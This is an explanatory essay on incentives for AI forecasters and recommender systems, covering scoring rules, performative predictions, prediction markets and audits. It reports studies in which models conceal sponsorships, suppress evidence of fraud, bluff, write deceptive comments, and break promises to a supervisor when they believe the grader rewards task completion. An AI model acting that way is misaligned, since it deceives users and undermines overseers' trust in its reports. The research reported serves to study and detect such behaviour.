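*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reviews two experiments with 2,012 participants, in which persuasive conversation led people to choose sponsored e-books much more often than a traditional search page did. In a follow-up choice between keeping the book and taking $1, the groups did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether the persuaded customers were worse off.

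Users may be able to counter a deployer's influence with a short prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on twelve models and found that a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them, though this remedy did not apply to harmful products. Its success with other products suggests that the models followed the deployer's suggestion only until the user asked for something more specific.

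### Telling the truth against an assigned interest

Models often stay truthful even when a lie would benefit the deployer. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about flight prices, durations or stopovers. Even in the Confidence Game, the language model did not always bluff on hard tasks.

Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, gave 16 models a scenario in which they could protect a company's profits by suppressing evidence of fraud and harm. Most suppressed the evidence, but some resisted.

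Models that avoid false statements may still leave out important facts. When users in Wu and colleagues' experiments asked to book a specific flight, the models often mentioned a sponsored alternative. They concealed the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user wanted, but it did not disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time.

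Models that report facts honestly may not report probabilities honestly, since probabilities are harder to check. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' game, most models exaggerated even when prompted to be honest.

### Siding with the grader

Whether a model behaves truthfully can depend on what it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these copies were not the publicly released o3.

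The researchers changed the models' beliefs by training them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. Asking the models whose wishes they followed would not have worked well. When a prompt set a grader's preference against a user's, some models recognized a test and sided with the user because they thought the test rewarded that answer.

One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the models could not simply imitate an example. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

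| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late copy had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents, so the documents about a ruthless grader did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed honesty earned the reward, even though it also believed OpenAI's leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

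Both sets had to describe a conflict because, in early experiments, models that learned only what one party wanted tended to assume that the others wanted it too. A model that followed the grader could therefore have been trying to please the user.

The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that the late copy had simply become better at obeying any authority in the documents.

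To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please different parties and tested whether the method could identify which party each version was trained to please. It usually could, but on three of four tests it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader.

The experiment did not involve forecasts. Training on real outcomes with a proper scoring rule should give this kind of model little reason to distort its forecasts. The risk is greater when someone judges a forecast before the outcome is known. If graders reward plausible reasoning about 2040, a model that seeks their approval may report the probability that the graders will find most convincing.

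### Instruction, habit or goal

Suppose a forecasting system gives its deployer's clients a 78% chance of success but gives otherwise identical companies 70%. It may be following an instruction, repeating a habit that earned rewards in training, or pursuing a goal of helping the clients. Each explanation implies different results when a tester changes the situation.

| Change | Following an instruction to raise clients' forecasts | Habit of giving clients high numbers | Goal of helping clients |
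|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | Bias disappears | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Make a low forecast better for the client | Forecast stays too high | Forecast stays too high | Forecast becomes too low |
| Let the system delay bad forecasts | No new bias | No new bias | System delays clients' bad forecasts |

The habits a model learns in training can be flexible. A model rewarded for helping clients in many different ways might learn to look for new ways to help, and its behavior would be hard to distinguish from pursuing a goal.

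The models' flight recommendations look more like a response to instructions than an attempt to make money for the company. Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1% to 20%, and the models responded to it less consistently than to the cost to the user. A model trying to earn the commission should have responded to its size, although some models recommended the sponsored flight so often that a larger commission could hardly raise the rate. Instructions don't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even after the researchers told them to consider only the user's interests.

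*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) rebuilds the WhiteStone insider-trading scenario so that researchers can change one clause at a time. Under one clause, a report that names a non-public source cancels the trade and forfeits its gains. If a model hides the insider tip equally often without that clause, it probably isn't hiding it to protect those gains.

The late copy of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other, which a fixed habit cannot explain. The model may have learned a general habit of working out what graders want, or it may seek their approval, either for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish between these two reasons for seeking approval.

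A tester could try to distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification by convincing the model that its grades no longer affect it. The first should keep pleasing the grader, while the second would have no reason to continue. Saying so in the prompt might not be enough, since the model could take the statement for another test. The tester may have to retrain the model, as Højmark and colleagues did, which a customer who can only send it questions cannot do.

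## When the forecast changes what happens

A forecaster that aims only for a good accuracy score can still gain by misreporting if its forecast affects the events it is scored on.

Suppose a city wants to build either a tram line or a tunnel, whichever is more likely to open on time. A deployer's system gives the tram a 60% chance and the tunnel a 10% chance. The city pays the deployer a fee minus $500 times the squared error, but it can score only the forecast for the project it builds.

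If the deployer reports honestly, the city builds the tram and the expected deduction is $120. If the deployer reports 5% for the tram and 10% for the tunnel, the city builds the tunnel and the expected deduction is $45. The deployer gains $75 by steering the city toward a project that will almost certainly be late, because its outcome is easier to predict. The lie can't be detected from the outcome, since nobody learns whether the tram would have opened on time. The tunnel forecast was honest, so the deployer's record stays well calibrated.

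In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the reader always picks the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule gives the same score if "on time" and "late" swap labels. Under such a rule, an honest forecaster expects its worst score when the chance of finishing on time is 50%, and a better one as that chance moves towards 0% or 100%. The forecaster therefore expects a better score if the city picks a project with a 10% chance than if it picks one with a 50% chance, even though the city would prefer the project with the 50% chance.

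Paying forecasters to improve an existing forecast creates a different bias. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two software developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved B's forecast. If she claims that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, and the expert can expect to earn money for correcting A's forecast.

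### Sometimes choosing the worse project

Chen and colleagues give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the score by that chance. Suppose the city builds the project with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. It then divides the deduction by 0.95 or 0.05, depending on which project it built. This cancels out each project's chance of being built, so the deployer expects to pay in full for its errors on both projects, whichever one the city favors. An honest deployer expects a deduction of $165, while one that reports 5% for the tram expects $316.

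*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to the ones less likely to be graded.

The drawback is that the city builds the tunnel one time in 20, knowing that it will probably be late. The city could cut the tunnel's chance to 1%, but would then have to multiply any deduction for the tunnel by 100. If the tunnel opened on time after a 10% forecast, the deployer would owe $40,500, compared with $8,100 when the tunnel's chance was 5%. Chen and colleagues show that in the market version of the scheme, the decision-maker's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of taking some action approaches zero. Many decision-makers also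 couldn't keep the promise. A hospital, for example, will not give patients a treatment it believes is harmful just to score a forecast.

### Paying the forecaster in shares

The city could instead ask which project to build and give the forecaster a stake in the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment rule that elicits honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling the forecaster shares in the project.

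Suppose each share pays $1 if the project opens on time. The city offers the first share for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents, and so on up to $1. A deployer that recommends the tram will buy about 60 shares, because each share is worth 60 cents on average and later ones cost more than that. The city can then infer the 60% forecast from the number of shares bought. The deployer pays $18.30 for shares worth $36 on average, an expected profit of $17.70. If it recommended the tunnel, it would buy about ten shares and expect to make 45 cents. The deployer now wants the city to choose well, because the payment is no longer symmetric. It profits from a project that is likely to open on time, but not from one that is predictably late.

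Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended action, but not about any other feature of its results. Any extra reward for accurately predicting the chance of a serious accident, for example, would tempt the deployer to recommend the project whose accidents were easier to predict. The city also has to put a value on every possible result, so that the shares pay more for better ones. If it consults several forecasters, it can't let any of them bet against the project, because that forecaster would then profit from bad advice.

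### Making forecasters compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) presents a way to get honest forecasts without choosing at random or assigning a value to every result. Two or more forecasters predict what would happen if the city built each project. Each forecaster's score is its own accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of the others. The city uses the most favorable forecast it receives for each project, then builds the project with the best one.

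Suppose two systems both correctly estimate a 60% chance for the tram and 10% for the tunnel. If both report those estimates, the city builds the tram and both score zero. If one reports 5% for the tram, the other's forecast still gets the tram built, and the system that misreported expects to lose $151 to its rival. If both report 5%, the city builds the tunnel and both score zero, but either could expect to win $151 by reporting 60% instead. Neither system gains any longer from making the result more predictable, because that would improve both accuracy scores equally. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can work whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

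In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained some models for ordinary accuracy and let them learn from their influence on the choice. They became more accurate about whichever action the simulated user took but less accurate across the eight actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. Models trained on the zero-sum score avoided both problems.

The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, and the scheme can fail if they don't. Suppose both systems know that the tram has a 55% chance. One also knows that the tunnel has a 50% chance, but the other thinks it has a 20% chance. The better-informed system can report 56% for the tunnel, get it built and expect to win $43 from its rival's mistake, while the city gets the slightly worse project. Two copies of one model would know nearly the same things, and in Hudson's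 simulation small differences between predictions did not lead to dishonesty. But zero-sum scoring doesn't remove a forecaster's outside interest in the decision. If both forecasters own shares in the company digging the tunnel, they may both understate the tram's chances.

### Forecasts that change the probability

The tram had a 60% chance of opening on time whatever the deployer said about it, but other probabilities change when people read the forecast. In the summer of 2014, a widely noticed forecast projected 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease. The forum post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes a later account that called the forecast a gross overestimate, but also a "call to arms" that helped trigger the international response. Nobody can say how many of the projected cases the forecast itself prevented.

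A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeated a choice task five times and saw after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behavior. Its prediction method stayed the same, but anyone looking only at its record would have thought it was improving.

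When a forecast affects the probability of an event, an honest forecast must still be right after people have read it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call such a forecast a *fixed point*. Suppose a deployer forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.2 points because people like to back a winner. If the deployer publishes 70%, the chance is 78%, and if it publishes 90%, the chance is 82%. The only fixed point is 80%, because publishing 80% makes the chance 80%.

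The quadratic rule nevertheless rewards the deployer for publishing 90%. Let *r* be the report and *f* the chance that results from it. The expected squared error has the same form as before, except that the report now affects the second term too:

(*r* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

At 80%, this is 0.160. At 90%, the inaccuracy adds 0.006, but the campaign's result becomes more predictable, and the total falls to 0.154. If each point in the report moves the true chance by α points, the best report satisfies:

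*r* − *f* = α(*r* − ½)

The best-scoring report is therefore too high when it is above 50% and too low when it is below. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, whichever smooth proper scoring rule the reader uses. Errors of more than 5 to 10 points were common in their simulations.

### Several honest answers, or none

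A forecast can also have several fixed points. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the probability of a run after readers reacted. By the paper's formula, however, a forecaster scored with the quadratic rule would do best to announce that a run is certain. This would raise the probability of a run to 94.6%, and the forecaster would score better because a near-certain run is easier to predict than an uncertain one.

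For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that keep the best report close to a fixed point, but these rules are impractical because they might put millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near 67% and a few cents when it is near 50%. They also favor either the lowest or the highest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee reports arbitrarily close to the truth.

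A better approach is to adjust each forecast toward what happened, without rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. In the crowdfunding example, a first forecast of 50% leads to a true chance of 74%. A forecast of 74% leads to 78.8%, and further corrections approach 80%. In the bank example, the same procedure ends at 10% if it starts a little below 60%, and at 90% if it starts a little above, so whether the bank is likely to survive depends on an arbitrary starting point.

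Training on past events, as Mantic did, also avoids the incentive, because a forecast can't change past events. Hudson warns that the incentive could return if a model learns to search for high-scoring answers, or if competition favors whichever models score best on live questions. A developer that kept the best performer each month might unintentionally select for models that influence the events they forecast.

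Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the influence itself is harmless, since people ask for forecasts to act on them, but that letting the system choose between fixed points is dangerous. In one example, a start-up's chance of success could settle at 10% or 90%, depending on what investors read. Heitzig proposes that the system report a range set by a fixed rule. Suppose the chance would be 40% if the system gave no answer. Publishing 40% would lower it to about 31%, and repeated corrections would take it down to 10%. Under simple assumptions about how people respond to ranges, the system would report 10% to 40%. The rule removes the system's choice, but an investor may not find such a wide range very useful.

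Some questions have no honest answer because any forecast leads to a different risk from the one it states. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast above 70% is therefore too high, since the extra care lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less is too low, since the risk stays at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which denies extra care to patients it would probably save.

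The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such questions have a correct answer if the forecast affects the result only through the action named in the question. But the unit then has the same problem as the city. A 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% risk, so a forecaster scored only on what happens would do best to claim that the extra care is useless. In a bank run, thousands of depositors react to the forecast, so there is no short list of actions to ask about.

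### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove any reward for influencing the outcome. Their *counterfactual oracle* is an AI system that earns a reward for its answer only when nobody sees it. Occasionally, at random, software hides the answer, waits for the event and scores the forecast. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the system earns no reward. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast, since no reward depends on how readers react.

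Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% when the newspaper publishes no forecast. The oracle reports 20%. Once people read the forecast, the chance falls to about 16%, according to Oesterheld and colleagues' formula. The forecast is about 4 points too high, but the oracle has no reason to cause a panic.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. When the network correctly predicted that a company would earn 10 with the prediction unread, publishing that prediction raised the profit to 13. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished predictions, but more training could not remove the error on published ones.

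Heitzig objects that anyone reading the oracle's answer knows that its assumption, that nobody will read the answer, is false. An investor deciding whether to back a start-up wants to know its chances now that other investors have seen the forecast. For a warning, it is more useful to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them. It would help a health ministry to know how many Ebola cases to expect if it did nothing, as long as it didn't mistake that number for a prediction of what would happen after it acted.

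The oracle also needs questions that software can score without anyone reading the answer. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, it has to test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden, or there will be no result to score. It also can't ask a second oracle the same question whenever the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle could then earn its reward by predicting how people would respond to the second one's answer. If the software hides one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only 1% of its forecasts, and the people who asked those questions have to decide without an answer.

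## Whether prediction markets draw out private forecasts

A customer who uses a scoring rule has to find a forecaster and ask it a question. A prediction market lets anyone who disagrees with the current forecast change it, and pays them if the change makes it more accurate. Traders who can trade only once do best by trading honestly, but those who can trade again later may do better by staying silent at first or by first trading against their own belief.

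### A scoring rule that traders share

In most prediction markets, people trade with each other. The economist Robin Hanson designed an alternative, the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, in which software is always willing to trade and a sponsor covers its losses. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, describe it as a scoring rule that traders take turns using. A trader who changes the forecast from *p* to *q* receives:

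*b* ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't

A negative amount means the trader pays. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the size of the stakes. In practice, the software sells contracts at a price that rises with each purchase, and buying until the price reaches 70 cents has the same effect as changing the forecast to 70%.

A trader can't change *p*, the market's forecast when it arrives. It can only choose *q*, and the part of the payment that depends on *q* is the ordinary logarithmic score, which is highest on average when *q* is what the trader believes. Suppose *b* is $100 and the market stands at 40%. A deployer whose system forecasts 70% expects to make $18.38 by moving the market to 70%, $16.22 by stopping at 60% and $15.56 by going on to 80%.

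Each trader in effect pays what the previous trader is owed, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening price to the final one. If this market opened at 40%, the sponsor would pay at most $92.

An expected $18 is much less than the $200 that secrecy was worth to the deployer in the 40-cent example. For the market to pay $200 on average, *b* would have to be about $1,088, and the sponsor could lose up to $997. Even then, the deployer could buy its contracts elsewhere before collecting the sponsor's money.

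### Two coins

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and each sees only their own result. A contract pays $1 if the coins match. The chance of that is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, so the market opens at 52 cents. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, with *b* set at $100.

Alice thinks the chance of a match is 60% if she sees heads and 40% if she sees tails. If she trades honestly right away, she earns an average of 0.019 in log score, or $1.93. But her trade reveals her coin, so Bob then knows whether the coins match. He moves the price to $1 or $0 and makes $67.30 on average, which leaves no profit for Alice to make on her second turn.

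If Alice does nothing on her first turn, Bob trades on his own coin and moves the price to 60 or 40 cents. Alice then knows both coins and makes $67.30, while Bob makes $1.93. She earns about 35 times as much by waiting as she would by trading honestly on her first turn.

She could also *bluff*, or misreport early to profit from correcting the price later. Suppose she sees heads but sells until the price is 40 cents, as if she had seen tails. This costs her $6.82 on average. If Bob believes her, he will be certain of the wrong answer. Even if he stops trading when the price is one cent from $1 or zero, Alice makes about $460 by correcting him. So Bob should not trust her first trade.

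*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) analyzes the case where both traders reason this way. If the traders' information is independent, as the coins are, there is an equilibrium in which Alice leaves the price alone on her first turn whatever she has seen, so Bob learns nothing from that turn. Apart from some special cases, this is the only equilibrium.

### When traders hurry and when they wait

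The coins are *complements*, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Knowing one coin barely improves the forecast, but knowing both makes it certain. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) shows that a trader's expected reward is the amount by which its information reduces uncertainty about the outcome, given what is already public. With complements, that amount is larger after the other trader has revealed information.

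Information can also be a *substitute*, meaning it is worth less once others have revealed theirs. Chen and colleagues give the example of customers who each bought a product from the same batch. If the manufacturer used good materials, 1% of the products break within a month, and if it used poor ones, 10% do. Each customer's experience is separate evidence about the quality of the materials, so it is worth most before any other customer has shared theirs.

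Suppose Alice and Bob each have a clue of this kind that is right 80% of the time, and the event starts at 50%. With *b* at $100, Alice expects to make $19.27 if she trades first and $12.65 if she waits for Bob. Chen and colleagues prove that when the clues are independent given the outcome, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity. When the clues are unconditionally independent, as with the coins, honest trading is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once.

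When a market has more than two traders with independent information, they wait even longer to reveal it. Gao and colleagues find that no trader reveals anything until everyone who leaves the market before them has made their last trade. If traders could choose when to trade, they would all trade at the final moment.

If two forecasting companies have polled different voters, their information is close to substitutes, so each should try to trade first. If one company has a good estimate of what a takeover bidder can afford and another knows what the seller will accept, their information about whether the takeover will happen is closer to complements, so both have reason to wait. Many cases fall in between. In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) studied forecasters whose errors follow a normal distribution. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, they predict promptly and honestly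 only if their errors are not too strongly correlated. Under the quadratic rule, they never do so if they can predict more than once. AI systems tend to make the same mistakes, so they may delay or distort their predictions even in a market that uses the logarithmic rule.

### Why "eventually" may be too late

In 2012, the economist Michael Ostrovsky proved that a market can overcome strategic trading in the long run. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) restates his theorem that, in every equilibrium, the price of a *separable* contract ends up reflecting everything the traders know. A contract is not separable if, for some set of starting beliefs, every trader could agree on a price while the contract's true value was still uncertain.

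The matching-coins contract fails. If both coins were fair, Alice and Bob would each put the chance of a match at 50% whatever they saw. Neither would have a reason to trade, although together they would know whether the coins matched. Kong and Schoenebeck call this a false consensus. A contract that pays only if both coins land heads passes, because anyone who sees tails knows it is worthless and will sell at any price above zero.

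Even for a separable contract, the theorem assumes unlimited rounds of trading and doesn't limit how long the price takes to converge. Chen and colleagues prove that when traders have independent information and can always trade again, no equilibrium reveals all of it in a finite number of trades. A city that has to choose between a tram and a tunnel by Friday can't wait for the price to converge. Closing the market on a fixed date doesn't help much if the city has to decide before then, because traders with complementary information will still be holding back.

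One remedy is to reduce the stakes of later trades. In Chen and colleagues' version, the gain or loss on each trade is multiplied by a discount factor that shrinks with every turn. They prove that the price then approaches the right answer exponentially fast in any equilibrium. But the discount needed to make people trade immediately can be extreme. In the coin example, Alice would earn more from honesty than from silence only if each turn were worth less than 17% of the one before. Even then, she could gain by bluffing if Bob believed her.

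Ban changes the formula so that each forecast's score depends on when the trader made it, instead of applying one discount to the difference between two forecasts. Under fairly mild conditions, a steep enough discount then makes it an equilibrium for traders to report honestly and promptly. The exception is when the outcome and one trader's information together determine the other's information, as in the coin example, where Bob must have heads if the coins match and Alice has heads.

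Any discount also reduces the reward for news that actually arrives late. A steep discount would bring out existing information sooner but give traders little reason to keep researching. Ban considers paying every trader according to the accuracy of the final forecast, which would give Alice and Bob a common interest in getting it right. However, people who know nothing could join and collect the same payment.

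### Traders who want to move the price

The traders considered so far care only about profit within the market. Suppose a deployer also gains $2 elsewhere for every cent it adds to the price, as in the earlier example of the deployer with 200 contracts. If its system forecasts 70% and *b* is $100, the deployer maximizes its expected gain by pushing the price to about 89 cents. Raising *b* to $500 lowers that price to about 77 cents.

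In a market, unlike with a published forecast, other traders can profit by correcting a distorted price. The deployer gives up an expected $13.74 by pushing the price to 89 cents instead of 70, and another trader who also believes the probability is 70% can expect to make the same amount by moving the price back. If the correction comes before anyone acts on the price, the deployer takes that loss without influencing any decisions. Hanson has argued that manipulators can make a market more accurate, because they give informed traders more to win.

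This defense works only if someone else knows that 70% is about right and has the money to trade on it. When only the deployer has good information, other traders can't tell a manipulated price from a well-informed one. Evidence on how quickly real markets recover is mixed. Galanis cites a field experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, who randomly shocked the prices in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

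In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with one very rich trader whose estimate was biased. The trader could move the price temporarily, by an amount that grew with its share of the money in the market. The distortion lasted longer when other traders copied the market price or were slow to revise their views. Early studies that found prediction markets accurate mostly used platforms that capped each person's stake at a few thousand dollars, whereas some newer platforms allow millions.

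A large bet alone doesn't show that a trader was trying to mislead anyone. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader who bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, and a sincere trader with good information would have moved the price in the same direction.

### What AI traders did

The theorems assume that each trader can infer what the others know from their trades. Galanis tested whether language models can do this. Three AI agents traded in turn under the logarithmic rule, each starting with £1,000. The contract depended on the answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Each agent knew some of the answers, and together they knew enough to price the contract perfectly.

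Galanis ran 3,500 markets in January 2026 with eight models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, and 576 more in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price came within 10 cents of the contract's true value.

| Contract pays if | True answers | Each agent knows | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two answers are yes | All yes | One answer | 66.0% | 80.6% |
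| All three are yes | One no | One answer | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three are yes | All yes | One answer | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two are yes | All yes | Two answers | 22.2% | 16.7% |

All four contracts are separable, and three honest trades would have been enough to bring each to the right price. The second contract was easier than the third because the last agent to trade knew that one answer was no, which made the contract worthless. The fourth contract is a disguised version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people must work out the color of their own hats from what others don't say. The models could describe the puzzle when asked, but none seemed to recognize it in the market.

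On the fourth contract, better models were wrong in a different way. Across all the January teams, 30% of these markets ended within 10 cents of the wrong extreme. In April only 10% did, but 66% ended near 50 cents, which is uninformative. Labs have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

The agents could also post public comments in half the markets, but this made no detectable difference to accuracy. In the January markets, their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments averaged 40. Galanis treats the gap as a sign of hoarding, though people also write less in public comments than in their own notes. Better evidence comes from another AI model's judgments of whether each comment revealed what the agent knew, withheld it or lied. When Galanis told the agents the results of earlier markets, including that comments had not affected accuracy, the odds of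 a more deceptive comment rose by a factor of about 2.4. Telling them to maximize their profits over the whole market had no clear effect.

A good strategist loses nothing by revealing its information after its last trade. But these agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when no agent had its last turn in round 6, and the agents who traded first and second were no more open on their final turns than on earlier ones. They withheld information, but their behavior did not resemble the strategy that Gao and colleagues derived.

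### Ten traders with one opinion

A market of AI traders also needs them to make different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a factual question was true. The correlation between their errors was 0.70. If *N* traders have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

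*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.70, ten traders are equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders, and so are a thousand. The ten-agent market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy of the model alone (70.2%), and using 40 copies didn't help.

Much of the correlation came from preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In the model Tulu 3, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Between models from different families, the correlation averaged 0.40, which would make ten traders equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. The questions tested common misconceptions, so models trained on the same myths may have agreed more than they would about future events.

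Begin and colleagues also told some agents to work out the truth and bet against it. With five dishonest agents out of ten, the market was right 59.2% of the time and a debate between the agents was right 67.3% of the time. With nine dishonest agents, the market was right 59.6% of the time and the debate only 44.0%. The market's accuracy probably didn't fall as the debate's did partly because agents kept their winnings and losses from one question to the next, so those who bet against the truth had less to bet with later.

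When software made the dishonest agents skip any bet where the true answer already cost more than 65 cents, the accuracy of a market with nine of them rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues imposed this rule, although they describe the result as adversaries deterring themselves. The agents also had nothing to gain outside the market, whereas a deployer that earned $2 elsewhere for each cent it moved the price might keep betting.

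### Trusting the AI that wins

Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that prediction markets could settle which AI forecaster to believe. He worries that a company or government might bias its AI, so that two systems give different forecasts of how a president would perform. He would trust whichever system wins money from the others by betting. A system that bets on biased beliefs will lose money to one that doesn't, even if it does well on benchmarks.

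Sustained profit is good evidence of skill but weak evidence that a system answers questions candidly. A deployer can bet as though an event has a 70% chance while telling the public 55%, because its profit depends only on the bet.

Profit can also be a misleading way to judge forecasters. In the coin market, Alice makes $67.30 by staying silent and Bob makes $1.93 by trading honestly, although their coins are equally informative. Choosing the forecaster with the higher profit would mean choosing Alice, who hid what she knew until it was worth the most. In Galanis's January markets, the agent that traded third made about £20 on average, while the first lost £58 and the second £100, even though most teams consisted of three copies of the same model.

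Alexander also suggests ignoring the individual systems and using the market price, which is safer because the reader doesn't have to believe anything a trader says. He expects cheap AI labor to put hundreds of agents on each question and reduce the error to the theoretical minimum. Begin and colleagues' results suggest that the reduction depends on how different the agents are, and that hundreds of copies of one model would add almost nothing.

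Someone also has to pay for markets on questions that few people want to bet on. Even if every question were yes-or-no, sponsoring a market for each of the 100,000 forecasts in Mantic's batch could cost up to $6.9 million, with *b* at $100 and an opening price of 50 cents.

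## Audits, sealed forecasts and legal duties

To find out whether a deployer skews the forecasts it publishes, an outsider needs those forecasts, the deployer's trading positions and the outcomes. The deployer's trading profit alone isn't enough to tell.

### Testing for shading

An auditor can test whether forecasts are biased in the deployer's favor by subtracting the outcome (1 or 0) from the published probability of each resolved forecast. The auditor keeps the sign of the result if the deployer stood to gain from a high forecast and reverses it if the deployer stood to gain from a low one. If the forecasts are honest and calibrated, the results should average about zero. If the deployer shifts every forecast by 5 percentage points in its own favor, they should average about 0.05.

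Luck makes this hard to see, because an honest forecast of 50% is always off by 0.5 in one direction or the other. The number of independent forecasts the test needs is:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/*d*)²

*d* is the amount of shading and σ is the standard deviation of a single result, which is about 0.5 when probabilities are near 50%. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting shading. Detecting a 5-point shading takes about 780 forecasts, and a 20-point shading about 50. A deployer that published ten forecasts a week could shade them by 5 points for 18 months before there were enough forecasts for the test.

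Forecasts that depend on the same economy or election provide less evidence than independent ones. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of forecasts provides only as much evidence as 100 independent ones. That is enough to reliably detect shading of 14 percentage points, but not 5.

The test can also wrongly flag an honest deployer. Suppose the market correctly prices every contract at 50 cents, while a poor system forecasts 60% or 40% at random. The deployer believes the system, publishes its forecasts unchanged, and buys when the forecast is 60% and sells when it is 40%. Every forecast is off by 10 percentage points in the direction of the deployer's position, and after about 200 forecasts the test would probably indicate shading.

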